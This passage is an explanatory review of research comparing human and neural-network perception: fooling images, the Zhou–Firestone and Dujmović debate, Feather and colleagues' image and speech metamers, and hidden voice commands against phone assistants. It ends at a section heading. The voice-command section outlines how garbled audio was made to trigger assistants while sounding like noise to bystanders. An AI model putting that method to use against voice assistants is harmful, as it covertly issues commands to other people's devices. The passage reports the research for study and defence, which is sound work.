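Similar caution is needed with the blog post, which counted only people and images whose scores were significantly above chance. By that standard, the share of people who agreed with AlexNet's first choice over its second falls from 91% to 31%. But about half of random guessers would pass the original test and only a few per cent would pass the stricter one, so the two percentages have different baselines. The stricter test is also very hard to pass when each person has few trials. On the static images, where a person needed at least five matches out of eight, only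 8% of people passed.

### Choosing the wrong answers

To recognise an object, a person has to come up with its name from everything they know. To choose between two labels, they only need some reason to prefer one. If a person has a reason to prefer the network's label on a share r of the trials, and tosses a coin on the rest, the expected score is

score = r + (1 − r) ÷ 2

If people guess at random between the two labels whenever they have no reason to prefer one, they can score 74% by having a reason on only 48% of the trials, and 62% by having one on 23%. This formula favours the network because it assumes that people's reasons never point to the label the network didn't choose.

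The value of r also depends on the foils, which are the wrong answers people can choose from. Dujmović and colleagues showed this with ten of the 48 patterned images, each presented with the network's label and three foils. For one group of 100 people, they drew the foils at random from Zhou and Firestone's set of labels. For another 100, they picked foils that shared some obvious feature with the image. For example, the network calls an image containing a fluorescent orange curve a "volcano", and the foils they picked for it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

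For the same ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% of the time with competing foils, barely above the 25% expected by chance. By the formula, adjusted for four options, people had a reason to choose the network's label on 33% of trials with random foils and 5% with competing foils. People could evidently tell from the orange curve that the answer was something bright and glowing, but not that it was a volcano. The network had assigned the label "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels, including all three competing foils.

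Firestone objected that the researchers had picked foils that looked right to them, and then found that these looked right to other people too. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that this was a danger, and did not claim that agreement would fall to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. But random foils have the opposite bias, because they rarely have anything in common with the image and so make the network's label look good by comparison.

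The choice of image affects agreement as much as the choice of foils does. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five looked most and least like the named object. They then tested new participants on both sets of images, using random foils. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most similar images and significantly below chance for the least similar. For one "tile roof" image, 75% of people agreed with the network, but for another about 17% did. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels for both sets.

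This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network has a roughly human notion of a tile roof, since any image that fit such a notion should look at least a little like a roof. It also casts doubt on whether the 48 images in the original experiments were representative. Firestone defended them as an unbiased sample because he and Zhou had used the images displayed in Nguyen and colleagues' paper. But researchers seldom choose their illustrations at random, and an image with a visible link to its label makes a more striking figure.

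### Images that nobody could guess

For some kinds of fooling image, people guessed the network's label little more often than chance. When 198 people chose from ten labels, they agreed with the network on 26% of the images made to fool ImageNet classifiers. Agreement was lower for images made to fool digit classifiers, at 13.5% for patterns and 10.4% for static, where chance was 10%. Some of the small excess over chance for patterns came from people's general tendency to answer 0 or 1.

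People's agreement with the network varied widely even among images of the same kind. In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reported agreement ranging from 5% to 59% for individual patterned images and from 3% to 53% for static ones, again with ten labels to choose from. People also reported far less confidence in their answers than the network's 99.6%.

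Dujmović and colleagues got the clearest result, using static they made themselves. They started with random pixels and changed them by gradient search until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned a label with more than 99% confidence. Then they showed 200 people three of these images, along with photographs of the labelled object, and asked which image contained it. People did no better than chance, and they identified no single image at a rate significantly above chance. The task was easier than naming the object, because people knew what to look for and had only three images to choose from.

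People may have done better on the evolved static because those eight images had faint objects in the centre, and people had seen all eight on every trial. A gradient search, which adjusts every pixel slightly at once, may not produce such shapes.

In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people would do better on images that fool many networks. They searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label, and removed any that looked like the labelled object. With random foils, people agreed with the networks on the remaining 20 images more often than chance. With competing foils, chosen this time with the help of suggestions from 20 other people, they agreed less often than chance. The participants agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they were seeing something in the images other than what the networks had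 responded to.

### What the two sides disagree about

The journal published Firestone's review with the replies from Dujmović and colleagues, and much of the exchange is about what Zhou and Firestone had set out to prove. Firestone compared the question to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most lose very little. Likewise, if nearly everyone does slightly better than chance, the images can't be totally unrecognisable. He added that Nguyen had written to him and Zhou that that phrase "might have been an overstatement".

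Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's paper had claimed only that it is possible to make unrecognisable images, not that all its images were unrecognisable. They also pointed out that Zhou and Firestone had gone well beyond the modest conclusion. In their 2019 paper, Zhou and Firestone wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement" and concluded from the bagel-and-pretzel experiment that people can appreciate features deeper than colour or outline.

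The diet argument is sound, but it supports only the modest conclusion. The volcano experiment is strong evidence against the claim about deeper features, because agreement nearly vanished once the foils shared the superficial features. AlexNet's second choice was a poor test of that claim. When a network is 99% confident in one label, all the others share the remaining 1%, so little confidence separates the second choice from the rest, and it need not be the label that a person would find most tempting.

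The two sides disagree less about whether unrecognisable images exist than their titles suggest. Firestone accepted that people do no better than chance on the gradient-made static. He argues that human eyes are too coarse to pick up the relevant detail, so the failure may be poor evidence about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main explanation, because the same evolutionary search produced both images that people could guess and images that they couldn't, and there is no sign that only the ones they couldn't guess depended on invisible detail. This answers Firestone's point for the patterned images, but it is less convincing for the gradient-made static, which came from a different search.

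### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, turned the dispute into a general argument about how to compare minds and machines. He borrowed Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a native speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar and has only run out of memory.

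Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness was hiding what they knew. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference from humans than its inability to speak.

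Firestone draws three rules from this:

- Give the machine human limitations. When Elsayed and colleagues (2018) put a model of the retina in front of their networks, a change that turned "cat" into "dog" for the networks had to be large enough to look doglike to people as well.
- Give people the machine's limitations. This is where he places the fooling images. A person might describe one of them as grey bars on a swirling background, but AlexNet has no such label and has to pick the best of the 1,000 it has.
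- Fit the task to each system. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small crop of a photograph and then fail abruptly when the crop shrinks a little more. Networks declined gradually on the crops chosen for people, but failed just as abruptly on crops chosen for networks.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also warns that a human point of view can distort the interpretation of such experiments.

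By this argument, a network is not at fault merely for giving a meaningless pattern the name of an object. Zhou and Firestone argue that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier cannot express that difference.

A fixed list of labels doesn't explain the network's choice, because people who also had to pick from a list usually chose a different label. On the gradient-made static, they had no useful preference. The list doesn't explain the network's confidence either, since a classifier can spread its confidence over many labels. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people might look just as confident if their choices were counted as votes and the totals put through softmax. But multiplying every score by ten before applying softmax leaves the ranking unchanged and pushes the top label towards 100%, so this calculation could produce almost any confidence.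 Rankings are a better comparison. On average, AlexNet's first choice out of 1,000 labels ranked ninth or tenth out of 48 among people's choices.

A fixed list of labels also doesn't explain why searches could fool the digit classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues retrained with a label for fooling images, or CLIP, which has no such list.

Firestone gives an example of a failure that the distinction can't explain away. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and fine detail didn't matter. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

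### Faint changes to photographs

People are somewhat sensitive to the changes that mislead networks. Elsayed and colleagues flashed altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and found that people were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the alteration had pushed networks towards "dog". Human accuracy fell by less than 10%, whereas the networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that such changes influence what people perceive.

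These pictures are adversarial examples, so they don't test whether people can guess a network's label for a fooling image, which has no real object underneath the pattern. A small bias in people's choices means that the change is not completely invisible to them, and that people and networks share some sensitivity to it. A faint pattern laid over a cat might nudge someone towards "dog", but the same person might still see nothing in a square of static that a network labels a dog with 99% confidence.

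## Images matched to a network's inner activity

The search that produces a fooling image raises a network's confidence in a label, such as "volcano", without starting from a picture of a volcano, so people who don't see a volcano in the result haven't missed one. In 2023, Feather and colleagues generated synthetic images called metamers, each made to match the activations that a particular photograph produces at one stage of a network. Then they asked people to name what each metamer showed. If a network discards only the details that people don't need to recognise an object, the metamer of a dog photograph should still look like a dog.

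In 2019, Feather, Durango, Gonzalez and McDermott made images to match the activity that other images produced in three networks, VGG-19, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101. They showed these images, called metamers, to 16 people, who recognised those matched to early layers but not those matched to the last layers. The 2023 study covered many more networks, checked the matches more strictly and tested several possible reasons why people couldn't recognise the images.

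### From a photograph to its metamer

The 400 photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which networks don't train on. There were 25 for each of 16 everyday categories. Five of the categories were animals, such as dogs and elephants, five were vehicles, and six were objects such as clocks and ovens. The procedure below is for one photograph and one stage of one network.

1. Run the photograph through the network and record every activation at the chosen stage. This list of numbers is A.
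2. Make an image of white noise. Each colour value is random but close to mid-grey, so the image looks like faint speckle.
3. Run the noise through the network, record its activations A′ at the same stage, and calculate the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ ÷ ‖A‖.
4. Take one step of gradient search, which changes all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch.
5. Repeat the last two steps until there have been 24,000 changes.

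The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by ‖A‖ puts stages with large and small activations on the same scale. A perfect match scores 0, and an image that produced no activity would score 1.

Each step could move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1 at first, and this limit halved after every 3,000 steps. In total, the steps could move the image nearly 6,000. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the distance from solid black to solid white is only 388, so the limit didn't keep the image near the noise it started from.

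Feather and colleagues started from white noise to avoid favouring any kind of object. They also left out the smoothness constraints that researchers often add when visualising what a network responds to. Such constraints make an image look more natural whether or not the network has kept anything natural about it. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) argues that this choice matters, because differences in the quantity being minimised are the main reason earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. It recommends comparing networks without added constraints, as Feather and colleagues did.

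The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks, hinders the search. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a unit outputs 0 for the noise and a large number for the photograph, a tiny change to the noise leaves the unit at 0, so the calculation in step 4 finds no direction that would help. Feather and colleagues avoided this by calculating each step as if the ReLU at the matched stage left every number unchanged.

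A reviewer of Feather's 2019 paper asked why the search didn't match the numbers before they reached the ReLU. That would have been a stricter target, because the image would also have had to reproduce differences between negative numbers, all of which the ReLU sets to zero.

### Why one match is enough

In a feedforward network, which only passes numbers forward, a perfect match at one stage produces a match at every later stage, including the label, as long as nothing bypasses the matched stage. Networks of the ResNet family have shortcuts, which carry numbers past a few layers and then add them back in. Matching only the main route would leave the shortcut unmatched, and the difference would return where the routes join. Feather and colleagues therefore matched these networks only at points where all the routes had rejoined.

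Real matches are also slightly inexact, and a near match at one stage could in principle become a bad mismatch at a later one. The grey-speckle detector described earlier turned 10,000 tiny changes into a confident "dog" because they all pushed in the same direction. So Feather and colleagues compared the final-stage activations for metamers and photographs across 219 stages of their visual networks. For 209 of those stages, the average correlation was above 0.99.

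In the 2019 paper, Feather and her co-authors took metamers made to match their originals at a late layer of a network and compared the activations at an early layer. There, a metamer and its original were no more alike than two randomly chosen inputs. The layers in between remove the difference.

### What counted as a match

Because the mismatch never reaches zero, Feather and colleagues had to decide which images were good enough to show to people. They required a close match on three measures. Spearman's correlation checks whether the two images rank the units in the same order, from least to most active. Pearson's correlation checks whether the activations rise and fall in proportion. The third measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, also takes account of their size:

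SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (sum of squared activations ÷ sum of squared differences)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the mismatch from the search converted to decibels, using the formula −20 × log₁₀ (‖A − A′‖ ÷ ‖A‖). A mismatch of 10% gives 20 decibels, and one of 1% gives 40. The correlations can't replace it, because an image that exactly doubled every activation would score perfectly on both but have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels.

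Feather and colleagues set a separate pass mark for each stage, because two unrelated photographs can produce quite similar activations at one stage and very different ones at another. A correlation of 0.8 might therefore be impressive only at some stages. They measured a million random pairs of training images at each stage, and a metamer passed only if it fell outside the range of those pairs on all three measures.

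The network also had to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. ImageNet classifiers choose from 1,000 labels, 231 of which belong to one of the 16 categories. The most probable of those 231 counted as the network's answer. For networks without labels, Feather and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top. Very few images met the first requirement but not this one.

A reviewer of Feather's 2019 paper doubted whether its images were really metamers. Some of their activations had a correlation of only about 0.9 with those of the originals, and the deeper layers seemed harder to match. The search hadn't found the original photograph, which is a perfect match, so perhaps the images looked like noise because the search had stopped too early.

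The 2023 data make it unlikely that poor matching explains why people failed to recognise the images. If it did, people should have done worse on the stages with poorer matches, but the quality of the match predicted human recognition weakly or not at all. There is also no reason to expect a good search to end up near the photograph. In the toy model with ten detectors, speckle could match all ten numbers exactly and still be random in 9,990 other directions.

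### Why people named the object

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object rather than to tell the metamer from the photograph, because a network trained only to name objects needn't preserve everything people can see. If the network has the same invariances as the part of human vision that recognises objects, that part responds to both images in the same way, and people should give both the same name. A metamer that people can't name would also fail the traditional same-or-different test, because nobody would mistake it for the photograph.

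One reviewer of the Feather paper pointed out that this test is looser than the traditional one and would let some visible distortions through. Another considered it too strict, because human vision serves many purposes and these networks serve only one. That objection would be stronger against a same-or-different test, since this test involves naming objects, the one task most of these networks had learned.

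People took the test online. A cross appeared for 300 milliseconds, then a photograph or a metamer for another 300, and then patterned noise to cut off further processing. Sixteen icons followed, one for each category, and the person clicked on one. Participants saw each of the 400 pictures only once, either as the original photograph or as a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original.

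Feather and colleagues included a few trials that showed one of the icons, and dropped anyone who got more than one of these trials wrong. Before the main test, people also had to get at least 7 out of 12 right on a mix of photographs and metamers. If this screening biased the results, it probably raised people's scores on the metamers.

People and networks choose from the same 16 options, which meets one of Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison. The brief display puts people at a disadvantage, because they can't study the picture for hidden shapes. But it was long enough for them to recognise most objects in ordinary photographs. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named 89% of these photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least about as well.

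### What people could recognise

Six of the study's experiments on images bear on how general the failure is.

| Experiment | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifiers | AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, CORnet-S | 22 |
| Larger training collections | two CLIP encoders, a large vision transformer, two SWSL networks | 21 |
| Learning without labels, ResNet-50 design | SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL | 21 |
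| Learning without labels, AlexNet design | IPCL | 23 |
| Training against texture bias | ResNet-50, AlexNet | 21 |
| Older model built on biology | HMAX | 20 |

The first five networks all learned from ImageNet. At the time, four of them ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, which made them serious candidates as models of human vision. The second five learned from far more images. CLIP learned from photographs paired with text, and the SWSL networks learned partly from a collection of roughly a billion images.

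All ten networks gave the same overall result. Metamers from the earliest stages looked much like the original photographs, and people named them easily. Recognition fell as the matched stage got deeper, and was close to chance (1 in 16) at the latest stages. Many metamers from the latest stages look like coloured noise.

People could not recognise the objects in the metamers, although the networks classified the metamers as well as they classified the original photographs. The networks' performance is not a separate finding, because the experiment included a metamer only if the network gave it the same category as its original.

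The scores for single stages are fairly reliable. In the first experiment, the five networks had 36 stages in total, so each person saw about ten images per stage, and the whole group made over 200 judgements for each stage. If the group had guessed at random, its score for a stage would usually have been within about three percentage points of the 6% expected by chance.

The nearly blank images made by Gupta and colleagues often scored higher than real photographs. CLIP's late-stage metamers are harder to dismiss as products of unusually high scores, because a metamer only reproduces the activations of a real photograph.

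### Looking for a pattern in the errors

People who score at chance on an image may still get some information from it. If everyone called the metamers of cats "dog" and those of dogs "cat", accuracy on both would be zero, even though people could tell the two groups apart.

To rule this out, Feather and colleagues pooled the answers of 104 people from every experiment that included the standard AlexNet or ResNet-50, and made a 16-by-16 table of how often people gave each answer to each category. They then split the people into two random halves and compared the halves' tables, repeating this for 1,000 splits. The two halves made the same kinds of mistake for early stages, but for late stages their mistakes agreed no more than expected by chance.

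Another possibility is that a few recognisable images were mixed in with hundreds of unrecognisable ones. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, a minority of easy pictures accounted for much of the agreement between people and AlexNet. Feather and colleagues looked for such pictures with 40 more people and a version of AlexNet trained on photographs with random noise added. They used the answers from half of these people to pick out the 50 most and 50 least recognisable metamers.

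For metamers from a middle stage, the other half of the people also did much better on the first 50 than on the second 50. For metamers from the final stage, there was no reliable difference, so the images that had seemed easiest were just those on which the first group had made lucky guesses. This network's final-stage metamers were therefore about equally meaningless, unlike the evolved images from 2014.

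HMAX is an older and much shallower model of the visual system than the deep networks. It alternates layers of filters with layers that pool their outputs, a design based on two types of cell in the visual cortex. By its last stage, people found its metamers about as hard to recognise as those of the deep networks. A model can therefore produce unrecognisable metamers without many layers or large-scale training, though these may still be the cause in networks that have them.

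### Learning without labels

Training on labels was an obvious possible cause of this mismatch between networks and people. A classifier only has to pick which of 1,000 names applies to a picture, so it can discard any details that don't help with that choice. Children learn to see with very few labels, so their visual systems might keep more information.

Feather and colleagues tested this on four self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. During training, each network receives two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops, and adjusts its weights to bring their embeddings closer together. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and IPCL also push the embeddings of different pictures apart, but the fourth network, BYOL, does not. Each network had a counterpart with the same design that had learned from labels.

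The results hardly changed. People's recognition fell from stage to stage and approached chance at the last. At intermediate stages, the metamers of some self-supervised networks were easier to recognise than those of their counterparts, but people still named few of them correctly, and the images looked little like the originals.

This is strong evidence against labels as the main cause. A network that has to distinguish each training picture from the others, including pictures of the same kind of object, must keep much more information than the object's name. Researchers also chose the invariances these networks were trained to learn, such as invariance to cropping, because people share them. The networks learned these invariances, but they also became invariant to many other changes.

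### Texture and unusual images

Classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Such a network is likely to classify an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. If the network represents little more than texture, its metamers might lose the shape of the object, and people would fail to name them for that reason.

Researchers can reduce this bias by training a network on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the collection in which the textures of each photograph are replaced with those of an unrelated image. The object keeps its shape, but its texture no longer helps to identify it. Feather and colleagues made metamers from a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained in this way. People found them as hard to recognise as metamers from the standard versions, and the differences between the two kinds of training were tiny and statistically insignificant.

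The appearance of the metamers also suggests that the networks do not keep texture as people see it. Most late-stage metamers of a dog show no fur or dog, whereas one would expect patches of fur in the wrong places if the networks had kept that texture.

A network can also resemble people in how well it copes with unusual pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes or blurred photographs. Networks trained on very large datasets are better at this. If coping with such pictures depends on having human invariances, these networks might also have metamers that are more recognisable to people.

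Feather and colleagues compared 26 networks on two benchmarks of this ability. The correlations between benchmark scores and how well people recognised the networks' final-stage metamers were −0.16 and −0.17, slightly in the wrong direction and well within chance. With only 26 networks, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant on the usual test, so the comparison could have missed a weak link. But the benchmarks are a poor guide to which networks have recognisable metamers. A network can become much better at recognising a sketch of a dog while its late stages still respond to noise as they would to a photograph of one.

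### What it means to pass or fail

A model that just copied its input would pass, so Feather and colleagues treat the test as an addition to tests of whether a model can do the task and whether it predicts human behaviour and brain activity.

A metamer can pass the naming test for two different reasons. An early-stage metamer usually passes because it looks almost the same as the photograph, which only means that the network hasn't discarded much information yet. A late-stage metamer that looked different from the photograph, but still like a dog, would be better evidence of human-like invariance. The naming test gives both the same score, but a same-or-different test on the same images could separate them.

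Choosing from 16 categories makes the test easier than real recognition. The experiments with fooling images showed that a hint of colour or outline can be enough to pick the right answer from a short list. This matters most for networks with middling scores, because people may be choosing correctly without seeing the object clearly. The short list can't explain why people scored near chance.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because failure rules a model out as a full account of how people recognise objects. If the account were complete, people would recognise all of the model's metamers, so a few hundred unrecognisable ones are enough to refute it. This holds even if the search samples the metamers unevenly. Uneven sampling would make models harder to compare, though, since one might score better only because the search tends to find its more recognisable metamers.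 Feather and colleagues know of no reason to think this happened, but they can't exclude it.

The brain may still contain a network's representation when people can't recognise images matched to it, because people may use other information as well. For example, listeners use averages of a sound over time to recognise textures such as rain, but they can't understand a sound that matches only the averages of a spoken sentence, so the averages aren't enough for recognising words. Similarly, a late stage of ResNet-50 might correspond to something in the visual cortex even if people don't rely on it to name a dog.

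A reviewer of the Feather paper raised a deeper objection, asking whether other people would recognise an image matched to the activity of every neuron in one person's brain. If they wouldn't, unrecognisable metamers would be a normal feature of any system that recognises things, and would not set networks apart from people.

Nobody can run this experiment on a brain, because it requires access that researchers have only to networks. Feather and colleagues answer that a recognition system doesn't have to work this way, since certain changes in training and design make a network's metamers much more recognisable to people. That is a good reason to think such invariances are avoidable, but not direct evidence that human brains avoid them.

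### Encoders since 2023

The networks in the second experiment date from 2022 or earlier. No similar naming test with people seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026 for DINOv3 or other recent encoders, so it is unknown whether people would name their late-stage metamers correctly more often.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers from several more recent network designs, including vision transformers. They matched stages at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, using 40,000 steps of gradient descent. When they matched a single network, the images from the deeper stages were again unrecognisable. But they judged this by eye, and their scores come from other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so their description of some metamers as more "human-like" still needs to be tested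 with people.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes MetamerGen, a system that passes features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to an image generator. People judged whether the resulting scene was the same as the original or different. The generator has learned to produce realistic pictures, so it adds plausible detail where the features leave something out. Its output would look like a scene even if noise could produce exactly the same features.

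## Sounds that speech models recognise and listeners do not

Metamers of speech networks have a forerunner in security research. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues played garbled sounds near a phone, which carried them out as spoken commands. The title is a phrase that Google Now, then Google's voice assistant, often mistook for "OK Google", the words that activate it. Vaidya and colleagues wanted a sound more useful to an attacker, one that the assistant would treat as a command and a bystander would dismiss as noise.

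### Garbled commands

A speech recogniser usually begins by cutting a recording into short frames and reducing each frame to a few numbers, called acoustic features, which describe how the sound's energy is spread over different frequencies. The later steps receive only these features. Vaidya and colleagues took recordings of commands, kept roughly the features that a recogniser needs, and built new sounds from those features alone. The results resemble metamers for the recogniser's first stage. But they could not inspect Google's system, so they could check only whether the phone responded, not how closely the new sounds' features matched those of the original recordings.

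The researchers tried five commands on a phone in a quiet room, and all the sounds they had selected worked. The selection was strict, since two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates and the final choice favoured sounds that online listeners had found hard to understand. The experiment therefore shows that such sounds exist, but not that garbling a command usually produces one.

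Other listeners then wrote down what they heard. Vaidya and colleagues scored each answer by the number of speech sounds that would have to change to turn it into the command, divided by the number in the command. For "OK Google", the median score was 0, a perfect transcription, for the clear recordings and 1 for the garbled ones. People heard the garbled ones as "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "ok cocoa". Some of these answers keep the vowels or rhythm of the original, so some listeners picked up part of the sound even when they missed the words.

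In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the test with two phones and prerecorded background noise. Four of the researchers judged whether each listener's transcription meant the same as the command.

| Command | Phones, clear version | Phones, garbled version | People, clear version | People, garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
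| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only the garbled "OK Google" worked as intended. Garbling cut people's understanding of it to a quarter but showed no clear effect on how often the phones recognised it, with 40 trials behind each phone figure. The phones failed to recognise the garbled "airplane mode" command more than half the time. Garbling "Call 911" made it harder for the phones to recognise and, if anything, easier for people to understand.

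Carlini and colleagues had listened to the "call 911" sound and believed it was unintelligible. They suggest that Americans were primed to hear the phrase because they know it so well. Vaidya and colleagues had noticed something similar with two commands that open websites. More people could guess Facebook, then the world's second most popular site, than the web comic xkcd, which ranked 1,428th.

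People understand speech partly by predicting it. A few recognisable fragments may fit only one common phrase, and the listener supplies the rest. Knowing the words in advance has an even stronger effect. On a web page of sample attacks for *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) withheld the text of a recording because listeners can understand the sound as soon as they know the words. The person who created such a sound is therefore a poor judge of whether others can understand it, which is a more serious problem here than it was for the image of five dots on a black square.

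Carlini and colleagues also attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they could inspect. Sphinx converts acoustic features into a sequence of speech sounds, and then into words. They first searched for audio that reproduced the features of a real command, but the results were no harder for people to understand than before. They then searched for audio that made Sphinx produce the right sequence of speech sounds, whatever the features. They also made each speech sound very short, because Sphinx is much less sensitive to duration than people are.

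Of 377 transcriptions of that version, one had the right meaning, compared with 74% for phrases spoken normally. Sphinx recognised one of the commands in 82 of 100 plays through a loudspeaker. When Carlini and colleagues placed a garbled phrase between two spoken ones, only 24% of people tried to transcribe it.

Changing the target is much like moving from an early-stage metamer to a late-stage one. People had some clues to the words when the sound matched the features, but almost none when it matched a later description of the sound. The comparison is imperfect because the shortened speech sounds must account for some of the difference. Sphinx is an older kind of statistical model rather than a neural network, so other kinds of model can also recognise words in a sound that people can't understand.

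### Testing for partial understanding

Lepori and Firestone (2022) argued in *Can You Hear Me Now?* that transcription is too demanding a test, because a person might know that a sound is speech, or catch a word of it, and still be unable to write it down. Lepori and Firestone used Carlini and colleagues' method for attacking Sphinx to garble 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine", and later some simple sums.

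In five experiments, they gave people questions with two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%.

| Question | People analysed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards? | 56 | 70.6% |
| Is this single clip speech? | 83 | 62.2% |
| Which word completes this phrase? | 70 | 67.6% |
| Which word completes this phrase, with the options hidden until the clip has ended? | 77 | 67.8% |
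| What is the answer to this sum? | 80 | 64.6% |

The result for the first question also held for five of Carlini and colleagues' own clips, on which people scored 68.9%. After the five experiments, Lepori and Firestone asked other people to transcribe a sample of the garbled clips. Those who heard a clip once got 0.6% right, and those who could replay it got none right.

Two-choice scores are easy to overrate, as with the fooling images. By the formula used for those images, a score of 67.6% means that people had a reason to prefer the right answer on about 35% of the trials, and that reason could be slight. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and playing them backwards reverses this, so a listener could tell the two clips apart without recognising any words. In the phrase test, the wrong option was the ending of some other phrase, so someone who made out only "crying"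 in "It is no use crying over spilled" could choose "milk" over "medicine". Lepori and Firestone had also picked the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to identify as speech.

The results for the sums are harder to explain away. A person needs both numbers and the operation to answer "six minus two". Someone who caught only "minus" could improve their odds by choosing the smaller answer, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the trials where that strategy fails. People got 67.8% of those right.

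But the listeners knew that every clip contained two digits and either "plus" or "minus", which left 110 possible sums. Someone whose phone picks up a burst of noise in a lift doesn't know which words to expect. The transcription scores near zero and the two-choice scores near 65% are both correct, and together they suggest that these sounds carry some information about the words, but that people can use it only if they know roughly what to listen for.

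### Metamers for two models of hearing

The garbled commands reveal a mismatch between people and a recogniser as a whole. Metamers can show where in a network it arises. Feather and colleagues made metamers for two networks trained to recognise words, using the same search as for images but changing a sound wave instead of pixels.

Both networks begin with a model of the inner ear, which training does not change. A two-second clip enters as 40,000 numbers that trace the sound wave. The ear model splits the wave into frequency bands and records how strong each band is over time. This produces a cochleagram, a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. A vowel appears in it as a few bright stripes, and an "s" as a patch at high frequencies. The cochleagram goes into a convolutional network of the kind used for photographs. CochResNet50 uses the ResNet-50 design. CochCNN9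 has nine stages and resembles an earlier network that researchers used to predict responses in the human auditory cortex.

The 400 clips came from recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. Each had a different word at its midpoint, which both the networks and the listeners had to name. Listeners typed their answer into a box that showed matching entries from a list of 793 words and accepted only words on that list. As in the picture task, each of the 20 listeners heard each clip in only one version, an important precaution given what happened with the hidden commands.

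The screening was stricter than for images. People had to pass a headphone test and then get at least 5 of 12 words right in a trial run that mixed ordinary speech with metamers. Of the 377 people who took the headphone test for the study's six listening experiments, 154 reached the main task. With ordinary speech, listeners did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory version, who named 86% of the words. Poor equipment or lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores on the metamers.

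The pattern was the same as in vision. Early-stage metamers sound much like the original recordings, and people can understand them. People's recognition fell markedly at the late stages of both networks, although the networks still assigned each metamer the same word as its original. Late-stage metamers sound like noise, and their cochleagrams look like noise too, so the speech isn't contained in fine detail of the wave that the ear model removes.

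Feather and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older, hand-built model of hearing, which filters the cochleagram for particular patterns of change over time and frequency. As with HMAX in vision, the failure doesn't depend on a deep network having learned the wrong thing. The experiments covered only models that assign a word to a short clip, not systems that transcribe whole conversations or audio-language models, which answer questions about audio.

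### One in 793 and one in 16

A person guessing at random would name the right word once in 793 tries, or 0.13% of the time. In the picture task, which had 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. A score of 6% over 400 trials is therefore no better than chance in the picture task, but in the word task it is about 50 times chance and shows that people understood some of the clips.

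The long list of words makes partial recognition hard to detect. Suppose a person perceives just enough to rule out half of the options. In the picture task, they choose among the remaining eight categories and score 12.5%, twice the chance level. In the word task, they still have almost 400 words to choose from and score about 0.25%, or one correct answer in 400 trials, which hardly any experiment could distinguish from guessing. Listeners do have one advantage over viewers, because any surrounding words they catch may suggest the one in the middle.

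So the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. If people name fewer of the metamers from a speech network than from an image network, the speech network isn't necessarily less like a person. Feather and colleagues used only the long list, so people might still do better than chance on late-stage speech metamers in a two-choice test like Lepori and Firestone's.

Even if listeners scored well on a two-choice test, the networks would still fail as models of how people recognise words. People could name the word in most of the original recordings, and a faint impression of "plus" or "minus" falls well short of that.

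### Training on altered sounds and altered cochleagrams

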